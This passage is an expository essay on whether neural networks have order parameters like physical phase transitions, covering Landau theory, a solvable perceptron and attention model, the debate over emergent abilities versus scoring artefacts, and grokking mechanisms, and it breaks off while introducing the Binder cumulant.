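# Order parameters and the sudden onset of abilities in neural networks

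## What is an order parameter, and can one be derived for a neural network?

An order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one phase of a physical system from another. In a magnet it is the magnetization, the degree to which the magnetic moments of the atoms point the same way. Iron's magnetization is zero above a critical temperature and nonzero below it. In 1937 Lev Landau based a general theory of phase transitions on order parameters, and physicists have since applied it to superconductors, liquid crystals and many other systems.

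Researchers have applied the idea to artificial neural networks because some of the networks' abilities seem to appear suddenly. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of error on example data. A network can fail at a task for most of its training and then succeed within a short stretch, and a small model can fail at a task that a larger one of the same design can do. These changes resemble water freezing, but the comparison means little until someone finds the network's order parameter, the quantity that corresponds to magnetization in a magnet.

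Physicists disagree about whether neural networks have an order parameter. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) includes a table that matches concepts from magnetic systems to concepts from neural networks, pairing spins with artificial neurons and total energy with the loss. The table's entry for "order parameter" has a question mark and the words "no correspondence" in the network column. That is roughly fair for large trained networks, but too pessimistic for small networks that theorists can solve on paper, since physicists derived an order parameter for one of them more than thirty years ago.

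### Landau's magnet

In a magnet, neighboring moments lower their energy by lining up, but heat favors disorder because there are vastly more disordered arrangements than orderly ones. The free energy combines these two effects. It is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, where entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements. A large system settles where its free energy is lowest. Temperature here is the control parameter, which an experimenter varies to move the system from one phase to the other.

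Landau wrote the free energy near the transition as a short polynomial in the magnetization m. With no outside field, up and down are equivalent, so only even powers can appear:

f(m) = a(T − Tc)m² + bm⁴

T is the temperature, Tc is the critical temperature, and a and b are positive constants. The slope of this curve, 2a(T − Tc)m + 4bm³, is zero at every minimum. Above Tc, the slope is zero only at m = 0. Below Tc, m = 0 is a local maximum between two minima at m = ±√(a(Tc − T)/(2b)).

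With a = b = 1, m is 0.1 at 0.02 below the critical temperature, 0.2 at 0.08 below, and 0.5 at 0.5 below. The magnetization rises most steeply at first: the first 0.02 of cooling raises it to 0.1, and the next 0.06 adds another 0.1. But it grows from zero without a jump, so physicists call the transition continuous, or second-order.

The curve f changes smoothly as the magnet cools. Only the position of its lowest point behaves singularly, because it follows a square root that starts at Tc. An order parameter is therefore different from what machine learning calls a progress measure, a quantity that changes gradually during training and tracks the build-up to a visible jump in performance. The order parameter identifies which valley the system occupies, and it can stay at zero and then suddenly become nonzero. In the magnet, the closest equivalent to a progress measure is the coefficient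 a(T − Tc), which shrinks steadily toward zero while m is still zero. An experimenter can track this coefficient through the susceptibility, which is how strongly the magnetization responds to a small applied field. The susceptibility increases as the valley flattens, and in Landau's theory it grows without limit at Tc.

### Jumps, crossovers and infinite size

In some transitions, called first-order, the order parameter m does jump. Landau's polynomial describes them if the fourth-order term is negative and a positive sixth-order term keeps the polynomial from falling without limit. An example is f(m) = rm² − 2m⁴ + m⁶, with r decreasing as the material cools. While r is above 4/3, f has one valley, at m = 0. Just below 4/3, a pair of shallower valleys appears well away from zero. At r = 1, f factors into m²(1 − m²)², so the valleys at 0 and ±1 are equally deep. Any further cooling makes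 the outer valleys deeper than the central one, so the value of m that minimizes f jumps from 0 to about ±1.

However, the valley at m = 0 survives until r reaches 0. A system that starts there can stay long after a state with lower free energy has become available, as supercooled water stays liquid below freezing. The state at m = 0 is then metastable, and when the change is observed depends on the system's history as well as on the free energy.

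All of this holds strictly only for an infinitely large system. The probability of finding a system at a given m is proportional to exp(−Λf(m)), where Λ grows with the system's size. Suppose one valley is deeper than another by 0.01. With Λ = 100, the odds in its favor are about 2.7 to 1, so the system spends plenty of time in both. With Λ = 10,000, they are about 10⁴³ to 1. As the control parameter changes, the odds therefore shift smoothly in a small system, and only in the infinite limit do they switch at a point. McKenzie (2025) makes the same point in *Emergence* about real magnets, whose singularities at the critical temperature exist only in that limit. Since real magnets and trained networks are finite, the useful question is whether the change sharpens as the system grows.

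A change that stays smooth at every size is a crossover, however fast it looks on a plot. According to McKenzie, spin ices and glasses change this way as they cool. McKenzie also cautions that a jump need not mark a new kind of state. Water's density jumps when it boils, but one can also turn the liquid into gas without any jump by taking it through high pressure and temperature.

### The phenomena in neural networks

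In grokking, a network generalizes to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. An emergent ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones of the same family. The control parameter is training time for grokking and model size for emergent abilities.

An induction head is a mechanism in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its central operation, attention, lets each position draw information from other positions in proportions that the network computes. Each unit that does this is called a head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. For example, if a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head predicts "Lovelace". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies the identity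 of each token to the next position. Induction heads tend to form abruptly during training.

Theorists find a third control parameter, the amount of training data, the easiest to handle, because free energy describes the state a network would settle into with a given amount of data. A network halfway through training has not settled, so a jump as the amount of data increases does not by itself establish that there is also a jump over training time or as model size increases.

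### A perceptron that learns from a teacher

The perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. One perceptron, the teacher, can label random inputs for a second, the student, which is trained to recover the teacher's weights from those labels. Here every weight is either +1 or −1.

*Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) showed that a student with discrete weights of this kind can jump to perfect generalization. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) worked out the theory for training with random noise, whose strength acts as a temperature. Kinzel's lecture *Phase transitions of neural networks* (1997) has the shortest version of the calculation.

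The order parameter is the overlap R, the average over all N positions of the teacher's weight times the student's. R is 0 when half the weights agree and 1 when they all do. By geometry, the test error, which is the chance that the teacher and student disagree on a fresh input, is arccos(R)/π. This is 50% at R = 0 and 0% at R = 1.

Let α be the number of training examples per weight and β the inverse of the temperature. Kinzel takes the limit of very noisy training with correspondingly many examples. In that limit one can put the test error in place of the training error, and α and β matter only through their product. The free energy per weight is

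f/T = βα·arccos(R)/π − s(R)

s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R)ln(1 + R) + (1 − R)ln(1 − R)]

Kinzel's printed entropy has the wrong sign in front of the bracket. The first term penalizes error, and the penalty grows with the amount of data. The second term, the entropy, depends on how many students have a given overlap. Of the 2^N possible students, nearly all have an overlap close to zero and exactly one has an overlap of 1, so entropy favors students that have learned almost nothing.

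Setting the slope to zero gives βα = π√(1 − R²)·artanh(R), which shows how learning proceeds as βα increases. The test error of the best state falls gradually at first, from about 45% at βα = 0.5 to about 39% at 1.0 and about 33% at 1.5. At 1.69, the imperfect state has R of about 0.58 and a test error of about 30%, and its free energy has risen to equal that of the perfect student. Above 1.69, the best state has R = 1 and a test error of 0.

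The imperfect valley persists beyond that point. The right-hand side of the slope equation has a maximum of 2.08, at R ≈ 0.83. Up to that value of βα, a student can stay trapped in the worse state while its error falls slowly from 30% to about 19%. Above it, the valley disappears and the student is no longer trapped.

There is a barrier because small departures from the perfect student, at R = 1, always raise the free energy. For example, flipping 1% of the perfect student's weights raises the test error from zero to about 6.4%, because near R = 1 the error grows as the square root of the fraction flipped. At βα = 1.69, this error adds 0.108 to the free energy, while the extra entropy from the choice of which weights to flip subtracts only 0.056. R = 1 is therefore always a local minimum of the free energy, and the student cannot reach it gradually from far away.

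The result also holds without noise. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved that in the noiseless case the best achievable error jumps to zero at about 1.249 examples per weight. Physicists had long relied on an unproven technique for this case. The jump does depend on the weights being discrete. When Barbier and colleagues kept the same architecture but drew the teacher's weights from a distribution in which some are zero and the rest follow a bell curve, the error fell smoothly and they found no transition.

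They also found a gap between the number of examples needed in principle and the number a known fast method needs. Their message-passing algorithm generalizes perfectly only above about 1.493 examples per weight, and they knew of no efficient algorithm that does better within the gap. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists at least four algorithms that solve the problem outside a window from roughly 1.0 to 1.5. A free energy locates the best state, but a given training procedure may not reach it, and near a first-order transition the state it does reach can be far from the best one.

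### Copy heads in an attention layer

A perceptron with weights of ±1 is very different from a language model. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives an order parameter for something closer, the copying head that an induction head relies on. The network in the paper has one attention layer with one head. It receives sequences of random tokens and must output the previous token at each position.

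A table of numbers describes what the head does, with one number for each pair of positions giving how much the first draws on the second. Lavie and colleagues used the symmetry of the task to reduce this table to a mixture of uniform attention, in which every position draws equally on all the others, and copy attention, in which each position draws only on its predecessor. The coefficients of these two patterns are the order parameters, and the number P of training sequences is the control parameter.

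The function they minimize is the negative logarithm of the probability of an attention pattern given the data. It accounts for how many weight settings produce the same pattern, so it acts as a Bayesian free energy. One part of it favors small, simple patterns, while the other favors patterns that predict the labels and matters more as P grows.

The kind of transition depends on whether attention uses softmax. Standard attention does, which converts its raw scores into positive proportions that sum to one. More copying then means less uniform attention, leaving a single order parameter. Its landscape has two valleys, one with weak copying and one with strong copying, which become equally deep at about 300 training sequences. At that point the copy coefficient jumps and the loss drops with it, so the transition is first-order.

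Linear attention, a simplification popular with theorists, skips the softmax. With little data, both coefficients are zero and the head contributes nothing. With more data, uniform attention grows continuously from zero, much as the magnetization does in Landau's magnet. Lavie and colleagues calculate that this growth starts at about 23 sequences in their example, though they put it near 100 when describing their experiments. Copying develops later and gradually. They calculate that it starts at about 322 sequences, and in the trained networks it begins to replace uniform attention at about 400. They classify this later change as a crossover because the symmetry of the landscape was already broken when uniform attention appeared.

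The derivation needs a fair number of assumptions:

- The internal representation of each token is infinitely wide, and the sequences are long.
- The assumed noise in the labels is large, which lets the theory replace the particular training set by an average over all possible ones.
- The tokens are independent and random, unlike those of any language.
- The network receives the correct copy as a label, whereas a language model has to discover that copying helps it predict the next token.

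Lavie and colleagues, however, checked the calculation directly. They trained networks with Adam, a standard training algorithm, at many values of P and measured the coefficients. They also sampled networks with a noisy variant of gradient descent whose long-run distribution is the one in the theory. Both sets of measurements follow the calculated curves closely, except in a stretch near the linear crossover where the noisy sampler strays from them. The Adam results include only runs that reached the lowest valley, so for linear attention the agreement shows that training can find the calculated state, but not how often it does. For softmax attention every run reached it, which is a stronger result and a slightly surprising one, given that a perceptron student can get stuck. A possible reason is that training moves through the space of weights and need not follow the slope of the reduced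 landscape, so it may be able to go around a barrier in that landscape.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax jump has no precursor, which would make the onset of copying impossible to predict from observable quantities. Their calculation doesn't establish this, because it compares settled networks trained on different amounts of data and does not follow one network over time. Some quantity might still rise steadily within a single training run before copying appears.

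*A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) gives another example, also in an attention layer that theorists can solve. The network relies on the positions of tokens when data are scarce and on their content above a threshold amount of data, and test error drops noticeably at the switch.

### Testing a proposed order parameter

Both worked examples start from a network simple enough to solve. Real models are too complex for that, so researchers have to start from a jump in performance, pick an internal quantity and propose it as the order parameter. Researchers can easily find a quantity that changes when performance does, so the proposal should meet some conditions.

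An order parameter should not be the score under another name, because accuracy cannot explain its own jump from 0 to 90%. The perceptron's overlap, R, meets this requirement even though R and the test error determine each other exactly. R is calculated by comparing weights, without any test questions, and the free energy written in terms of R predicts where the jump occurs.

The quantity should also take clearly different values in the two phases and stay near those values within each, as the copy coefficient does for softmax attention. A quantity that rises at the same rate before, during and after the change may be an excellent progress measure, but it doesn't distinguish the two phases.

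The last condition is that the change sharpens as the system grows. Physicists' standard check for this is finite-size scaling, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) recommends for neural networks. One measures the same curve at several sizes s, multiplies the distance from the critical point by s^(1/ν), where ν is a fitted constant, and checks whether the curves coincide. If they do, the width of the transition shrinks as s^(−1/ν), whereas the width of a crossover eventually stops shrinking. Halving the width takes twice the size if ν = 1 and four times the size if ν = 2.

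This condition takes the most compute to test, because it requires training many networks that differ only in size. Lavie and colleagues trained across a range of sequence lengths and vocabularies and found the boundary where their formulas predicted. This tests the boundary's position but not its width, which can't be measured from one large model trained once.

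## Is the jump in the model or in the way it is scored?

The best-known jumps in language models come from comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of them and described the change as a phase transition. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until the version with 13 billion parameters (weights), which did much better. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion.

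Wei and colleagues used "phase transition" to mean a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller models. Their evidence was the test scores, and they did not propose an order parameter.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets a single token right with probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of their size, so p should rise smoothly too. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, the accuracy is about p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p).

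For answers of five tokens, three models of increasing size might look like this:

| Chance of getting one token right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 60% | 8% | 2 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 | practically none |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, but accuracy seems to rise suddenly. On a 100-question test, the first model would usually score zero and appear unable to do the task, because it is expected to answer only about one question in 410 correctly.

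Errors on neighboring tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula is good enough to show what kind of change this is. If the loss per token is (c/N)^a, where N is the model's size and a and c are positive constants, then the accuracy is exp(−L(c/N)^a). Increasing L has the same effect as increasing c, so longer answers move the curve to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. If a = 1, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in size, however long the answer is. Because the rise does not sharpen as L grows, it is a crossover. It can still look like a jump if there are few models to plot. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the whole rise could fit between those two points.

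Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that the loss improved while the scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that multiple-choice grading has a threshold too. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit.

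"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests in three ways whether the jump comes from the scoring. One test gave GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct an answer) made the improvement smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact matching. This is the most convincing of the three tests because only the scoring changed, although four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth.

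Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In a hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 of 39 metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The 92% figure would be more informative if we also knew how often each metric is used, because two very common metrics would account for most of the cases anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics. The jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

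Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They used autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the autoencoders grew, but when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. So scoring alone can create a jump, but this doesn't show that scoring caused the jumps in language models. The researchers claim only that some reported sudden abilities are mirages, and they say that language models may have real ones.

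The original calculation assumes that a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but many systems always take the most likely token. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives S-shaped scores for this case too, again from a smooth law for single tokens.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found cases where the jump remains under a continuous metric, which is evidence that the scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained about 200 small transformers at each size, whereas most scaling plots show only one. The models of each size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The task was addition with numbers longer than any in training.

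At many sizes, accuracy across runs had two humps, one for runs that failed and one for runs that succeeded. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped, while the average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The two humps remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The second hump did appear abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, though most runs at that size still failed. Zhao and colleagues take these to be the minimum capacity for the task.

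The researchers couldn't train hundreds of large models, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and continued its training in 80 runs, each time starting with the last attention layer and the output layer reset. The training text was news mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. Across runs, the distribution of loss on the exam answers also had more than one peak, while the distribution of loss on the training text had only one. But guessing gives 25%, so the two groups differ mainly in whether the model learned to answer in a valid format. A model three times as large learned the format in every run.

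This closely resembles the finite system with two valleys in the previous section, where the odds of finding the system in each valley shift smoothly, though nobody has shown that these runs settle according to a free energy. Schaeffer and colleagues could also reply that the average over seeds is smooth, and that plotting one run per size is another case of having too little data. But they can't attribute the gap between the two groups to a discontinuous metric.

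In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the training text, rather than model size. Size is a poor guide to ability because training on more and better text also helps. They note that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. They trained more than 30 models on the same text and followed three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through training.

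The three models fell on the same curve. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) similarly reports that models of different sizes mostly changed at about the same loss on a synthetic recall task.

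For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tried continuous metrics, including the Brier score, and the threshold remained. They explain why the Brier score had seemed to remove it for Schaeffer and colleagues. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 is not progress on the task. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks in the original comparison. They had to assume how Schaeffer and colleagues normalized the score, but the general objection is sound, because a score that improves smoothly while staying worse than chance is not evidence that an ability is growing gradually.

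*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the original authors, helps explain the disagreement. It tracks individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to the listed options reduced this share to 40%, because the result then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. For example, a model that gives 40% to the right answer gets the question right if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong answers, but gets it wrong if all of it is on one. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability.

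Right and wrong answers can therefore both become more likely long before a model can distinguish between them. Du and colleagues count only that distinction as the ability, which is reasonable for an exam. Their threshold is real by that standard, but the probability of the right answer can still rise smoothly across it. For the math problems, they report only exact-match scores, so the original argument about scoring applies fully.

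### Why an ability might have a threshold

Neither seeds nor loss thresholds explain why a model should be unable to do something below a certain point. For one task, *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) proves such a limit under a simplified model of attention. The task is to answer questions that chain several lookups, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". Under that simplification, the information available at one position can spread at most threefold per layer, so a chain of D lookups needs at least log₃(2D) layers. Three layers can therefore handle at most 13 lookups, and four layers at most 40.

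Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers and found that later links in the chain needed more layers. The networks learned the chain only when the training targets included every intermediate link. A second set of 64 networks, trained with only the final answer as the target, all failed even on three lookups, so depth is necessary but not sufficient.

Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It refutes the view that every threshold comes from scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues never held. The bound also doesn't determine how performance rises once a network is deep enough. Scores on a test with chains of many lengths could improve gradually with depth. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can also look up one link at a time.

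Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) come closer to a theory of phases in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, and they explicitly call for order parameters for neural networks. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together (e.g. a telephone can't walk). Every training step used fresh sentences, so more training also meant more data. The network learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects fit together rose suddenly from almost zero to nearly perfect, and the losses on the separate tasks dropped too. Much later, it began to accept valid combinations of things and descriptions that it had never seen together.

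They explain this last change with percolation, the theory of when scattered links join into one large network. Each link joins a thing and a description that appear together in the training data. With few links, the graph consists of small, separate clusters. Past a threshold, one cluster connects a large share of the graph, and a learner could infer a missing pair by following the links. The threshold is near √(EK) links for E things and K descriptions. One category in their language has 90 things and 1,800 descriptions, so the threshold is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs. The share of the graph in the largest cluster is an order parameter in the strict sense because, in a very large graph, it is zero below the threshold and grows continuously above it.

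The theory predicts that four times as many descriptions should double the training needed before the change. Lubana and colleagues found this scaling in two measures, one of them a continuous probability. The ability to unscramble sentences came later, and four times as many descriptions required about eight times the training. They have no explanation for this. A bigger gap is that the cluster belongs to a graph of the training data, and they did not identify a matching quantity in the network's weights. The scaling also tests only when the change happens, not whether it sharpens.

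### What scores can and cannot show about phases

The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from October, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. But a sharp jump in a score used as an order parameter doesn't establish a phase transition, because p^L can look sharp when nothing in the model changes abruptly.

A smooth score doesn't rule out a jump in the model either. The usual smooth score is the loss per token, which averages over everything a model has to predict. Suppose a model acquires 1,000 equally important skills, each switching on abruptly at a different model size. Each switch accounts for only 0.1% of the total improvement in loss, so the curve looks smooth. Lubana and colleagues saw a mild version of this, in which the losses on single tasks dropped more clearly than the total loss. In the copy heads of the previous section,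 the loss did drop when the order parameter changed, but copying was that network's only task.

Loss can also fail to separate two phases because both fit the training data. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%.

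*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) studies Pythia, a family of eight open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. A single power law fits their losses almost perfectly, yet the paper claims there is a transition in how different abilities vary together as the models grow. The smooth loss is well supported, but the transition is much less certain because there are only eight models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, argues more cautiously that changes in behavior and changes inside a model need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

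The mirage argument has a limited scope. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the outputs of finished models of different sizes, often with large gaps between the sizes. Within a single training run, researchers can save the network as often as they like and measure its loss and weights each time. Exact-match scoring can exaggerate a jump there too, but the argument doesn't by itself explain away grokking, or any other jump that also appears in a network's loss during training.

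## What changes inside a small network when it suddenly generalizes?

Researchers can look for the cause of grokking directly because the networks that show it are often small enough to analyze part by part. In the standard task, researchers train a network to add some pairs of numbers from a short list, then test it on the remaining pairs.

### Embeddings that line up

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explained generalization through embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network learns for each symbol. Their toy model adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the total to a second network, the decoder, which produces the answer:

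(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b)

The decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings, so if E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, it must give both pairs the same answer. A network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 therefore also gets 5 + 9 right without training on it. Liu and colleagues call four embeddings related in this way a parallelogram.

Addition on the numbers 0 to 3 shows how this works. There are ten pairs if a + b and b + a count as one. Suppose the training set contains all of them except (2,2). Four of the training pairs, (0,0), (0,1), (2,3) and (3,3), have sums that no other pair shares, so they put no constraint on the embeddings. The other five are (0,2), (1,1), (0,3), (1,2) and (1,3), and they give two equations:

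- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 are both 2, so E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁.
- 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 are both 3, so E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂.

Let b = E₁ − E₀. The first equation gives E₂ = E₀ + 2b, and the second then gives E₃ = E₀ + 3b, so the embeddings lie evenly spaced on a line. Both 2E₂ and E₁ + E₃ therefore equal 2E₀ + 4b. The network has learned that 1 + 3 = 4, so it also answers 4 for 2 + 2.

Without (1,2) in the training set, the second equation no longer applies. E₃ can then be anywhere, and 2E₂ need not equal E₁ + E₃, so the answer to 2 + 2 is undetermined.

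The argument assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly and that the decoder never gives two different totals the same output. Real decoders can violate the second assumption. A flexible decoder can learn to output 3 at two unrelated points, which amounts to memorizing the two sums separately.

Liu and colleagues measure the structure with the representation quality index (RQI), the number of parallelograms among the embeddings divided by the number that correct addition allows. In the example, correct addition allows three. The nine training pairs guarantee all three, so the RQI is 1, but removing (1,2) leaves only one guaranteed. Random embeddings almost always have an RQI of 0.

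To predict how long the line takes to form, Liu and colleagues replaced the network's real loss with an effective loss, which is the average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over the parallelograms that the training data imply, divided by the sum of all the |E_k|². Under gradient descent on this loss, each kind of departure from the line shrinks exponentially at its own rate. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line doesn't change this loss. The next smallest, λ₃, is the rate of the slowest departure that has to vanish. They call it the grokking rate, and the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ₃.

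In the four-number example, with the sum of squares set to 1, λ₃ is 0 without (1,2), so the line never has to form. λ₃ is about 2.76 with the nine pairs and 4 with all ten, so with the tenth pair the line forms in about 30% less time.

The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated that the chance that a random training set forces the embeddings onto a line rises steeply when the set contains a fraction of about 0.4 of the pairs, or 22. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 rose sharply near the same fraction. Above it, networks trained on more data needed fewer steps, as the theory predicts, though the predicted and measured numbers agreed only roughly.

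The RQI is a reasonable order parameter for this toy model, with the data fraction as the control parameter, but it doesn't work as well for larger embeddings. Liu and colleagues point out that if the line occupies one dimension and the decoder ignores the others, the RQI can be near 0 even when the network generalizes. They also made the quantitative comparison for only one list length, so it doesn't show whether the threshold sharpens as the list grows.

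A bigger problem for explaining grokking is that the effective loss leaves out the decoder. The delay depends on it, as Liu and colleagues found when they varied the decoder's learning rate and its weight decay (a rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step). They sorted the runs into four phases:

| Phase | 90% training accuracy within 10⁵ steps | 90% validation accuracy within 10⁵ steps | Gap between the two |
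|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 10³ steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 10³ steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

Networks with fast, flexible decoders memorized, and grokking occurred at settings between those for memorization and comprehension. These are categories of performance, not phases in the physicist's sense. Raising the last cut-off from 1,000 steps to 2,000 would reclassify some grokking runs as comprehension without changing the networks.

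### A circuit that forms before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the complete mechanism in a network that groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. The network soon fitted these pairs, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

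The trained network adds two numbers, a and b, by rotation. Its embeddings place each number on a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Later parts of the network combine the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. For each possible answer c, the output is roughly a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and every term equals 1 when c is correct.

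This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores only about 1.4 out of 5. Nanda and colleagues checked the mechanism by deleting frequencies from the output. Deleting any of the five raised the loss significantly, while deleting nearly everything else lowered it by 70%.

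They turned these deletions into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss with only the key frequencies left in the output, so it falls as the rotation circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with the key frequencies removed from the output. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network shifts to using the circuit.

Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training data. Training loss and excluded loss both fell, while restricted loss stayed high. The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution.

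Test performance therefore did not reflect about 8,000 epochs of steady change inside the network. But some internal quantities changed sharply. The Gini coefficient, which here measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, was fairly flat during memorization and rose steeply during the final cleanup. This concentration behaves more like an order parameter than like restricted and excluded loss, the progress measures from the same run.

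Both progress measures require the five key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures are specific to this task and that they can't predict when the jump will come.

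### Does the change sharpen with size?

A gradual build-up doesn't rule out a phase transition, as Landau's magnet shows. Testing for one requires comparing systems of different sizes, but Zhao notes that grokking experiments usually have no built-in large-system limit.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied modular addition. They used p, the number at which addition wraps around, as the system size, and the fraction of pairs in the training set as the control parameter. They trained the same small transformer on 13 primes from 53 to 251, at 10 data fractions and with 50 random seeds each, for 6,500 runs in total.

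Bi and colleagues used the spectral head-tail contrast as their order parameter. They recorded the network's internal representations of held-out pairs and found the directions along which these vary most. The contrast is the logarithm of the ratio between the variance along the top five directions and the variance along all the rest. It is 0 if the top five hold half the variance and about 2.2 if they hold 90%. They averaged the contrast over the end of each run, so their experiment tests how the final state depends on the amount of data, not the jump during training.

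The contrast rose with the data fraction, and the rise was steeper for larger primes. To look for a common transition point, they adapted a standard tool, the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

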